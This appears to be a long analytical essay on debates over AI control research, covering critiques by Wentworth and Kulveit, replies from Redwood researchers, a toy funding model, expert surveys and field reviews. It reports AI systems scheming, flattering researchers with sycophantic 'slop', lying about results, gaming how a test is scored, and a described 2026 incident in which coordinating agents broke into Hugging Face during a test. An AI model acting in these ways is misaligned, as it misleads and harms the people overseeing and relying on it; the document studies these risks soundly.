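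The argument depends on step 3. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that checking research is generally much easier than doing it. If that is true of research on aligning superintelligence, a competent team should catch the slop.

### Seven more ways to fail

Wentworth then lists seven variations on the story in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which he thinks account for much of the remaining danger:

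- The company never asks its alignment team to use the AI on the problem, or has no such team.
- It asks, but its leaders mostly want the team to make the project look safe.
- It asks in good faith, but a large organisation is hard to steer and ends up using a simplified version of the solution that doesn't work.
- The AI is sycophantic and finds clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will succeed.
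- The team asks the AI to criticise or prove its own proposal. It comes up with arguments that convince these particular researchers, since these are easier to find than a solution.
- Somebody examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, which doesn't make its proposal right.
- A researcher devises a test to tell real solutions from slop, but the test measures something else.

One commenter objected that the first three are failures of management, which no technical research can fix, and that the other four would ruin any technical safety research, and asked why control should be singled out. Wentworth replied that technical understanding does help organisations. In a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, managers can use what engineers know, officials can base rules on it, and mediocre researchers are less likely to fool themselves. The commenter still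 disagreed about the first three, because a company whose leaders never ask for help won't benefit from better answers.

I think the commenter was right that the list doesn't count against control in particular. Wentworth conceded that other areas of AI safety have the same problems to some extent, and left them for another discussion. His argument from slop shows that control is insufficient. To show that control deserves less effort, he also needs to identify other research that would do more about slop, and his post doesn't compare control with any alternative.

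### Lessons that don't carry over

Control research might also teach researchers how to prevent scheming in early AIs, and some of those lessons might apply to superintelligence. Wentworth replies that control researchers mostly don't expect this themselves. He also doubts that findings about today's AIs would hold even after changes much smaller than the jump to superintelligence.

Wentworth's example is an AI that reasons at such length that its chain of thought is like the records of a whole society. Nobody could read more than a tiny part, and spot checks wouldn't help much, because any passage would depend on context from the rest. Some part of the society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole was well aligned. What the society discussed might also have little to do with what it did. He compares this to a charity that talks constantly about reducing poverty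 while having quite different effects.

He also considers a more realistic model with several generations of AI between the first useful one and superintelligence. In this model, it isn't enough to keep each generation from killing anyone, because the last one before superintelligence has to solve the final problem, the one before that has to make sure its successor does so, and so on back to the people who build the first.

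### Would anyone notice the slop?

Several commenters under *The Case Against AI Control Research* doubted that slop would go unnoticed. One suggested that if the AIs were solving old puzzles in physics and biology, and their surprising predictions kept coming true, people would know they could produce more than slop. Wentworth expects the same AIs to make real breakthroughs where somebody can check the answer and to produce slop about alignment, where nobody can. He thinks current AI already shows this pattern, since it does best in mathematics and programming contests. Training strengthens the pattern, because people who judge work they can't verify have predictable biases, and a model can score better by appealing to those biases than by being right.

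Another commenter thought that they would know if they were writing slop, and that an AI as good at alignment research as they were would know too. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a language model that could write excellent research if given the right prompt will, with a different prompt, write what mediocre researchers would write, because that is the most likely continuation. He saw no particular reason for it to think about what a better researcher would say. He accepted that the AI might understand these failures in some sense, but said that nothing in its training would make it try to prevent them.

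This is a plausible account of language models, but Wentworth's best guess was that strong AI was still about one major change of method away, as big as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, he said, it makes much less sense to extrapolate from the slop those models produce.

### What Shlegeris would and wouldn't concede

Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it very unconvincing as an argument that control should get less than, say, 20% of total safety research effort. His main reason was that it seems robustly good to prevent early AIs that scheme from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale. He thought this was common sense, and that the burden was to some extent on sceptics to show that such scheming wouldn't be a problem.

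He admitted that he had never justified an estimate of the problem's importance in detail. Doing so would mean predicting, for example, whether escaped AIs might push companies into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. Without such an estimate, his appeal to common sense does little to settle the dispute, because Wentworth could agree that scheming is bad and still think other problems are several times worse. The 20% figure is also quite modest, since it leaves four-fifths of the effort for everything else, and Wentworth hadn't proposed a figure of his own.

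Shlegeris also defined control differently, counting the problem of getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of it. Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler, but hoped to do more work on getting useful research. Shlegeris was keen for people to work on getting good research out of AIs that aren't scheming, the problem Wentworth called slop, but considered it separate from control. He and Wentworth therefore agreed that control doesn't solve that problem, but disagreed about how often the AIs doing the research would be scheming.

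Later in the thread, Shlegeris said he thought slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming, and asked whether Wentworth considered scheming unlikely at the relevant stage. Wentworth said he basically did, or at least that the AIs wouldn't scheme competently enough for it to be the main issue. He thought that if both problems stayed at about their current levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle.

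It seemed crazy to Shlegeris that huge numbers of scheming AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann wouldn't matter. Wentworth said his view didn't require that. He said the critical AIs might arrive before there were huge numbers of such AIs, or simple precautions such as reading the chain of thought might still work. The AIs might not scheme by default, or might fail because they didn't fully cooperate with each other, or the future might be too strange for this picture to apply. He thought these possibilities together were far more probable than the standard story about scheming. He gave no probabilities, and Shlegeris could have made a similar list of ways scheming could turn out badly.

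Shlegeris and Wentworth came closest to a technical argument when they discussed AIs that lie about their results. Shlegeris expected well-tuned versions of basic checks to help a great deal. Wentworth answered that some errors would get past these checks because people share them. For example, if most experts in a field believe something false, a model trained on their approval will probably agree with them, even if it "knows" better in some sense. He said this problem might not be very hard to solve, only harder than Shlegeris's example suggested. Shlegeris said he was already doing research that he hoped would help clarify it.

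### Handing over to trustworthy AIs

Greenblatt's reply challenged the goal in Wentworth's toy model. Another participant had argued that if superintelligence arrives within ten years, any method for aligning it will probably depend on new ideas from AIs, because unassisted people aren't close to finding one. Being optimistic about control would then mean believing that people can safely have controlled AIs invent research agendas, work that is very hard to check.

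Greenblatt didn't think the controlled AIs had to align a superintelligence. He proposed an "exit plan" in which people use them to build AIs that could replace every human safety researcher but aren't superintelligent. These successors would need to be well aligned, wise and good at open-ended work, so that people could hand the remaining problems over to them. He wasn't sure this would require new breakthroughs, and doubted it would require new research agendas. A researcher who works on safety evaluations similarly said the goal was a successor at least as trustworthy as a person. The researcher thought this was notably easier than aligning a superintelligence but might still be very hard, perhaps mainly because of scheming.

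The participant who had raised the problem called this a fair point and took back some of what they had said. They were still nervous about trusting AIs enough to stop monitoring them, because the approaches that seemed most likely to justify that trust also had the most unanswered research questions.

Greenblatt's plan is a real answer to the two-stage model because it makes the first task smaller, though it doesn't remove the difficulty in Wentworth's step 3. Somebody still has to judge whether the successors are trustworthy and wise, partly from work by AIs that nobody trusts yet, and slop could mislead people there too. But people can at least test an AI of about human ability before relying on it, which they can't safely do with a superintelligence.

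### Faster research of every kind

Other critics thought control might not help even if it worked, because companies would use the controlled AIs to build superintelligence as well as for alignment research. If AIs make every kind of science ten times faster, alignment research has no more of a lead than before. One critic added that companies would slow down if scheming made early AIs obviously useless for research, and that solving the problem would give them a reason to go faster.

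Shlegeris replied that the objection counts against anything that gives AI developers more options at that stage, though he said this didn't make it wrong. The critic thought it counted against most plans that don't include a pause in AI development, and wanted supporters of control to say openly that a pause was the second part of their strategy. Shlegeris said that control isn't a complete plan and isn't presented as one, and that it is generally a good bet to let developers get more safety while giving up less usefulness. He also noted that Redwood had already written that companies should be very wary of building wildly superintelligent AI, and should hold off for as long as weaker AI is enough.

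Somebody else suggested that control might favour safety after all, because a scheming AI would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capabilities research. This isn't obvious, since an AI might also fear that a future superintelligence would wipe it out along with everyone else, and want to slow its development. A commenter gave a simpler reason to expect a difference, arguing that progress in capabilities is easier to measure and therefore harder to sabotage unnoticed. Nobody in the thread had evidence about which effect was larger.

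The same critic of control said that a vast apparatus for extracting work from misaligned AIs could be a moral horror. Shlegeris sympathized with the worry, but thought the techniques he had in mind were objectionable only if it is wrong to stop an AI from taking over when it wants to. Greenblatt wanted people to find out what the AIs prefer and try to satisfy those preferences, for instance by preserving the AIs so that people can compensate them later.

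### What a billion dollars would buy

One reader liked the toy model but thought it needed numbers, so they made some up. They set the risk from early AI, in phase one, at 10%, taken from the range Wentworth had called sensible, and the risk from superintelligence, in phase two, at 99%. People have to survive both phases. Control research affects only the first risk and alignment research only the second. The reader assumed that the two fields are about equally neglected and tractable, and that each billion dollars adds 1 to the log-odds of surviving the phase it is spent on.

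If p is the chance of surviving a phase, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Adding 1 multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e, or about 2.72. The reader gave only rounded results, so the arithmetic in this table is mine:

| Where the first billion goes | Survive phase one | Survive phase two | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Control | 96.1% | 1% | 0.96% |
| Alignment | 90% | 2.7% | 2.41% |

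A billion spent on control adds about 0.06 percentage points to the chance of surviving both phases, while a billion spent on alignment adds about 1.5, roughly 25 times as much. In the reader's version, the first billion cuts the phase-one risk from 10% to 5% if spent on control, or the phase-two risk from 99% to 98% if spent on alignment. Those figures fit a doubling of the odds of survival, which is the effect of adding 1 to the log odds in base 2. They give gains of 0.05 and 0.9 points, a ratio of 18 instead of 25.

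The reader concluded that even 0.05 points of extra survival is worth far more than a billion dollars, so people should spend billions on both alignment and control, and the model isn't really a case against control research. This is right if there is enough money for both. But the dispute is about how to divide limited effort, and on that question the model supports Wentworth's position. By the same arithmetic, the next dollar always does the most good in the phase with the higher remaining risk, so the first $6.8 billion should all go to alignment. That would bring the phase-two risk down to 10%, and after that the two fields should get equal amounts. Control's share would reach Shlegeris's 20% only once total spending passed about $11 billion.

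These results depend heavily on the assumption that control does nothing for phase two. Shlegeris and Greenblatt reject it, since they want to use controlled AIs for safety research. If $1 billion spent on control also added just 0.05 to the log-odds of surviving phase two, its benefit would nearly double, from 0.06 points to 0.11. A lower phase-two risk would also help their case. If that risk were 50%, control would start to get a share after $2.2 billion.

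### Kulveit and the missing warnings

In March 2025 the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit published a critique, *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, which he had drafted before Wentworth's post. He presented it as mostly a guess about how things would go. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment goes reasonably well. If alignment goes badly, control may prevent the medium-sized disasters that would have frightened people into acting, but not the largest ones.

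Kulveit argues that societies already resist takeover by any single agent. In most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, he thinks the rest of the world would have stopped it anyway, and everyone would have learned something. If control stops it first, only the company finds out. Kulveit expects the company to announce that its safety systems worked as designed, since a full account could threaten its survival. In the comments, he compared control to a dam that holds back the floods people see every one, five or ten years, so that they feel safe and build houses by the river before a fifty-year flood comes.

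A supporter of control took the concern seriously but thought the helpful kind of disaster was unlikely, because it would need an AI capable enough to escape and do obvious damage but far too weak to succeed. A capable schemer would do better to wait. The supporter also said that much of what a scheming AI might do inside a company would never become visible outside, and that without control nobody would learn about it at all. They therefore doubted that avoiding looking for misbehaviour was the best way to get evidence of it.

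Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. He pointed to aviation, where regulators often acted only after people had died, even when the faults were already known. He also cited Sydney, Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot, which had alarmed people outside the laboratories. Proper control measures, he argued, would have prevented it. The supporter didn't think Sydney had done much to prompt a response.

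A commenter said it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit said he wasn't advocating that anyone create disasters as warnings. But the commenter had understood him to mean that people shouldn't prevent them, which is a fair reading of his argument, though he didn't propose allowing any specific disaster. His stronger point is about disclosure, and it could be addressed much less drastically by requiring companies to report what their control measures catch. Reports would preserve the warning without the damage, although they might well frighten people less than an accident would.

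Wentworth's readers had raised a similar worry. Shlegeris replied that it also applies to alignment research, and that control might catch an AI misbehaving. Kulveit rejected the comparison, arguing that some kinds of alignment research are more likely than others to keep working in stronger systems.

### Slop and unauthorised action in 2026

Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about whether scheming by early AIs is a large problem compared with everything else that could go wrong. Two reports from the summer of 2026 are relevant, one about scheming and one about other problems.

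Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. This is roughly the pattern Wentworth describes, in which AI does well at the parts that are easy to check and badly at the parts that need judgement. But Wentworth's argument requires experts to accept slop, and these researchers knew the questions well enough to reject the agents' work. The study also covered only two cases, and neither was about aligning a superintelligence, where no one has an answer to compare the results with.

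The other report concerns an incident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking abilities, many of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that agents supposed to be isolated had communicated on a large scale, and that hundreds had joined the attack. One of Wentworth's reasons for not worrying much about scheming was that AIs might fail to cooperate fully. Enough of these agents took part, though not all of them did, to make that reason look weaker.

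METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The incident is therefore a poor example of scheming in the full sense, since the agents don't seem to have been pursuing power or a long-term plan against their developers. It still supports Shlegeris's common-sense view that somebody needs to work on restraining AIs that take actions their developers haven't authorised. It also bears on Kulveit's argument, because it harmed an outside company and became public, as would the accidents he had in mind.

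Neither report settles the central disagreement. AI has produced weak research and taken unauthorised action on a large scale, but researchers can still only predict which of these will matter more once companies rely on AI to align its successors.

### Whether such arguments are worth having

Wentworth explained that he wrote *The Case Against AI Control Research* because other people had asked him to. He dislikes fighting over other people's agendas, which he said gives him headaches, teaches him nothing useful, and never seems to lead anyone else to do anything useful either. But enough people thought it was important that he was willing to try again.

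Several readers told him he was overlooking some of the effects of such debates. One guessed that much of their value comes from observers who are still choosing what to work on, and asked whether he had allowed for that. He said most of his uncertainty was about this effect and that he wasn't sure how to account for it. Another reader wrote that the post helped them decide which research to focus on. Someone else suggested that the people he criticised might change their minds slowly and never tell him, out of embarrassment or because they had forgotten where the idea came from.

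He wrote a little later that the discussion had been more civil than he expected, but he still thought basically nobody would do anything useful because of it. He could turn his own picture of AI into something like Yudkowsky's or Christiano's by changing about one big piece, but he couldn't find a comparable picture behind control. Its supporters seemed to him to be matching phrases without keeping track of what the phrases meant. He therefore preferred to write for people who already sensed that something was wrong with the agenda.

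The commenter who had praised the post gave a different reason to expect little from it. In the commenter's view, control researchers openly acknowledge that they aren't trying to solve the problems Wentworth considers hard, so telling them this won't change much. The commenter thought Wentworth would be more likely to change someone's work with a similar critique of debate or of a particular kind of interpretability, and doubted that usefulness to Wentworth was the right measure for the field.

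At least one commenter partly changed their mind. They had been among those asking for the post, and they talked to Wentworth at a workshop and "did update noticably", though not all the way to his position. They found it helpful to separate AI that is useful but no better than a fairly smart person at taking over the world, AI at von Neumann's level, and overwhelming superintelligence, because scheming is much more dangerous at the higher levels. They still didn't accept that control would stop working at the middle level. The conversation may have influenced them more than the post did, and they didn't report any change in their work.

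About eight months after the post, Wentworth explained why he had never answered Shlegeris. He thought some people had assumed that it was his turn to reply and that he was avoiding the argument. In his view, Shlegeris's comment "didn't really say much", because Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and then said that scheming still seemed important. Wentworth admitted that he hadn't argued strongly against that belief either. He wrote, "We've identified a crux", and added that not every debate is worth having.

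Unlike the participants in most of these disputes, the two sides here found their crux, which was how likely scheming is. But neither side supported its judgement. A full argument about that question would probably have been more useful to someone choosing a project than much of what they wrote.

The strongest report of a lasting effect is a comment written a year after the post. The commenter still thought about the post regularly when deciding which research outside control to prioritise. They didn't agree with everything in it, but called it the cleanest account they knew of how slop could lead to disaster. They didn't say which projects they chose or dropped as a result, so the comment is good evidence that they considered the argument when setting priorities, but weaker evidence that it changed those priorities.

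### Control research after the critique

By most signs, control research grew after January 2025, and nothing suggests that it shrank, though nobody in the dispute counted the people or money involved. In the months after Wentworth's post, people outside Redwood described control as gaining support within AI safety. A commenter under *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* noticed that OpenAI's latest statement on safety seemed to allow using a misaligned model under restrictions, although most readers would probably have read the passage as being about misuse by people. DeepMind's team has also begun its experiments on monitoring.

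The critics could still have slowed this growth without anyone being able to tell, because companies have reasons to invest in control that are unrelated to the Forum, including more capable agents and the Hugging Face incident.

A shift within control research would be easier to connect to Wentworth's critique. Shlegeris said in his first reply that Redwood hoped to do more on getting useful research out of scheming AIs, the part of its agenda closest to Wentworth's concerns. But he described this as something Redwood already wanted to do, and cited an earlier paper as a first step towards it. If Redwood's work has since moved in that direction, his description suggests that the critique had little to do with it.

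## Evidence from citations, surveys and structured debates

On LessWrong, a rebuttal can be about as popular as the post it answers and still get far fewer links. In December 2023 the LessWrong team posted *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, a table of how many links, or pingbacks, each post had received from other pages on the site. Yudkowsky's list had 870 karma and 158 pingbacks, while Christiano's reply had 862 karma and 27 pingbacks. Turner's plan for an AI that makes diamonds had 23 pingbacks, and Soares's objections to it had 6.

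Perhaps later authors keep discussing the list and forget the reply. That would matter for newcomers who explore the site by following links, since about six times as many links lead to the list as to the reply.

But LessWrong's users hadn't forgotten the reply. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) reported that after that month's nomination votes, the list ranked first among all posts of 2022 and the reply fourth. A likelier explanation for the difference in links is that people have more occasions to link to the list. An author who mentions the view that AI will kill everyone needs a link for it, and the list is the obvious choice even for someone who thinks it is wrong. Rebuttals that link to the list also add to its count.

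Some of these links are authors citing their own posts. One author joked in a comment on the table that without self-citations his posts would probably all disappear from it. The table's creator defended counting them, because popular follow-up work reflects well on the original post, but added a column that excludes them. Going by that column, 6 of the 24 links to Turner's diamond plan are his own, compared with 2 of the 159 to Yudkowsky's list and none of the 28 to Christiano's reply. (These totals are each one higher than before, perhaps because the table itself links to every post in it.) Self-citation explains part of the gap over shard theory but almost none of the gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

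For each post, the table also adds up the karma of the posts that link to it. One commenter preferred to rank posts by their own karma, adjusted for the growth in votes on the site over time. That growth makes it hard to compare posts from different years, but it can explain little of the difference between two posts published a fortnight apart.

Some criticism does get linked often. Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which criticises many agendas at once, had 41 pingbacks despite having about a third of the karma of Christiano's reply. People can cite it for a general position, whereas a point-by-point answer is useful mainly to someone discussing the same points. The DeepMind team's ratings, Steiner's critique of shard theory and Shlegeris's questions about RLHF aren't among the top 100 posts in the table, although Shlegeris's had been up for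 only a year.

None of this measures persuasion. Someone who read Christiano's reply and quietly dropped a project would leave no link.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. In this format, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. This is a more careful way of arguing than on the Forum, where people may fail to convince each other because they argue badly, in a hurry and in public.

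The project recruited 22 people to take part in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of these were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two were experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of this group.

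The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. The sceptics also read the case for concern and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These are the median answers to that question and some related ones:

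| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
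| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The small change at the top of the table overstates the effect of the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited greater concern about AI risk among politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three had halved an estimate of 60%, partly for that reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth now thought some AI takeovers would stop short of existential catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason. So events outside the project explain about half of the changes, and probably no more than three of the eleven concerned participants changed their estimates because of anything a sceptic told them.

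The two groups understood each other. At the end, each participant wrote down the best arguments on both sides, and the concerned group's account of the sceptics' case closely matched the sceptics' own. For instance, both accounts included the difficulty of killing literally everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, though they allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach.

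### Why the cruxes explained so little

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about whether an event would happen by 2030. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 best, and about an hour each on four of those.

For each crux C, a participant estimated how likely it was and how likely catastrophe U would be if C happened. The estimate for the case where C doesn't happen then follows from

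P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a crux that is 5–10% as informative as an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. A concerned participant puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower it to 6.2%. If the news doesn't come, their estimate must rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. At least half of each group had a crux about that informative.

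By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%.

One of the best cruxes for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR, or an organisation like it, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theory but said they would respond to a real demonstration. If several more years passed without such a finding, the concerned group would become slightly less worried. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

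Otherwise, the two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. Resolving one group's doubts would often not have changed the other group's views. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, mattered little to either group.

Much of the remaining gap between the two groups came from their starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and gave little weight to arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought first of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point was right.

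### From sceptics to alignment researchers

Nearly everyone in the six forum disputes would have been in the concerned group. Its members' initial estimates ranged from 4% to 65%, wide enough to cover much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, but the project was designed to study the gap between that group and the sceptics. People who already agree that AI could well be catastrophic have fewer basic assumptions to dispute, so they might find cruxes more easily. Wentworth and Shlegeris found theirs within one comment thread, though neither changed position.

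Other differences make agreement on the Forum less likely. Rosenberg and colleagues paid their participants and provided moderators who stepped in when discussions turned combative, and nobody had to give up a research agenda if they lost the argument. The project also measured a probability, and a researcher can move from interpretability to control without changing their probability of doom. The null result is therefore a good reason not to expect much from just making discussions longer and more polite, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers can't change each other's plans.

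Outside AI, scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report more changes of mind. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar in the last group explained that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition was right. These are self-reports and may be unreliable, but the scholars had run studies together, whereas people who disagree about aligning a superintelligence have no comparable study to run. The closest any disputant has come to this format is Turner's description of a published result that would make him give up his claim about reward.

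Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. They think this is probably because a trusted colleague who changes their mind must have learned something new. If forum readers are similar, one concession by the founder of an agenda could persuade more people than a much better argument from an outsider.

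### Two clusters of AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). People with strong feelings about AI risk may well have been more likely to respond.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that talk of catastrophe was overstated and that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so the clusters describe tendencies rather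 than two distinct camps.

The averages differed a lot by profession. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers gave 1.57 to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics gave 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But very few safety researchers took part. They made up 9.3% of respondents, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. All nine of their average ratings match multiples of one-seventh after rounding, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

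About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas like this, and Field concludes that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. But worry could instead lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The forecasting project also gives reason to doubt that explaining the concepts is enough, since some of its sceptics could explain instrumental convergence well and still weren't persuaded.

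The survey's main limitation for studying disputes on the Forum is that both sides would usually fall into the same cluster. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, both expect AI to be an agent that people may fail to control. Knowing how they differ from a sceptical engineer doesn't help predict which of them a young alignment researcher will agree with. The DeepMind team's ratings are more useful for that, though they don't record what changed anyone's mind.

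### How much work each agenda gets

Arb Research publishes a yearly survey of technical safety work. For *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the third in the series, its team processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every Alignment Forum post, then sorted about 800 links by agenda. They spent only around two hours on each entry, aren't specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. These are some of their counts of papers and posts:

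| Agenda | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | 44 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 |
| AI control | 22 |
| Monitoring of chains of thought | 17 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 15 |
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Debate between AIs | 6 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

SAEs have the most papers in the same year DeepMind's interpretability team gave them a lower priority. Many of those papers must have been under way before the team reported its results, and some may be critical of SAEs. The count still suggests that even a well-argued change of mind by one team doesn't quickly redirect a field. The figure for pragmatic interpretability is low partly because Nanda's team only announced its new approach at the end of November. Similar work also appears under other headings, such as steering and monitoring concepts inside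 a model.

Control accounts for 22 of the 800 links, or under 3%. The total rises to 45, or between 5% and 6%, if we include chain-of-thought monitoring and the safeguards that check a model's answers while it is in use. Shlegeris was unconvinced that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort, and by this measure it gets much less. The measure is crude, though, because a paper may represent a week's work or a year's, and companies don't publish much of what they do to monitor their own agents.

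RLHF belongs to what the review calls iterative alignment, the adjustment of trained models by the companies that make them. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on this "in some sense". It also lists the assumptions behind the approach. One is that AI won't deceive people successfully on its first attempt, which is close to what the critics of RLHF doubted. Most of the other agendas have far fewer people, and the estimates are loose. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* page gives 2 to 20 staff for research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

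The review has no separate heading for shard theory among its active agendas. It lists Turner under inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it is less likely to learn to misbehave in general.

Arb Research's review also lists published critiques of some of the work it covers, but at least one entry was unreliable when the review appeared. A commenter from AE Studio, whose work was in that entry, found that the listed critique didn't exist and that the titles of all three outputs were invented, apparently by a language model. The commenter didn't know whether other sections had the same fault, so it is safer to open the links when using the review to trace who has answered whom.

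### Have the camps hardened?

People sometimes say that the alignment camps have stopped listening to each other. One of LessWrong's annual reviewers wrote of "mutually incomprehensible camps". To test this, somebody would need figures for several years:

- how often researchers in one camp link to or cite another camp's work, and whether they do so to build on it or to dismiss it;
- how often the people a critic names reply, and how long the exchange lasts;
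- whether the camps still publish in the same places and go to the same events.

Raw counts of links would be misleading because camps grow and shrink. Suppose control researchers write 20% of all alignment posts. If everyone else linked at random, 20% of their links would go to work on control. If the actual share fell from 15% to 5% over two years while control researchers still wrote 20% of the posts, that would be a sign that divisions between camps were hardening. Researchers would also have to be sorted into camps, which is awkward for people like Shah, who has publicly agreed with parts of several.

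The pingback table can't provide this evidence because it counts the links to each post without recording which camp they came from, and its figures for 2022 posts are a single snapshot. Field says that online debate about AI risk has begun to turn tribal, with insults such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". But the survey took place only once, so it can't show a trend, and those insults are mostly exchanged between people who worry about AI and people who don't.

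The evidence from the threads is mixed. Wentworth wants researchers on the hard problems to form a mostly separate community, and he did not answer Shlegeris's main reply. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt answered Wentworth in 2025 in the same place, and at about the same length, as Segerie's critics had answered Segerie in 2023. The camps may also never have been close. One reviewer praised a 2022 post for trying seriously to engage with other people's research, which the reviewer felt was "quite rare in the field" even then.

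Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page offers a little evidence of common ground. It matches current agendas to a list of core difficulties drawn up by davidad, with 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for the tendency of a goal-directed AI to resist correction. This shows that someone can still describe most of the field in one vocabulary, but the reviewers did the matching, so the researchers on those agendas may not think in these terms.

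Arguments also still spread between camps. A commenter on the 2025 review wrote that control was probably making doom more likely "by decreasing the chances of canaries" (early warnings). Kulveit had made the same argument that March, though the commenter didn't mention him and may have thought of it independently.
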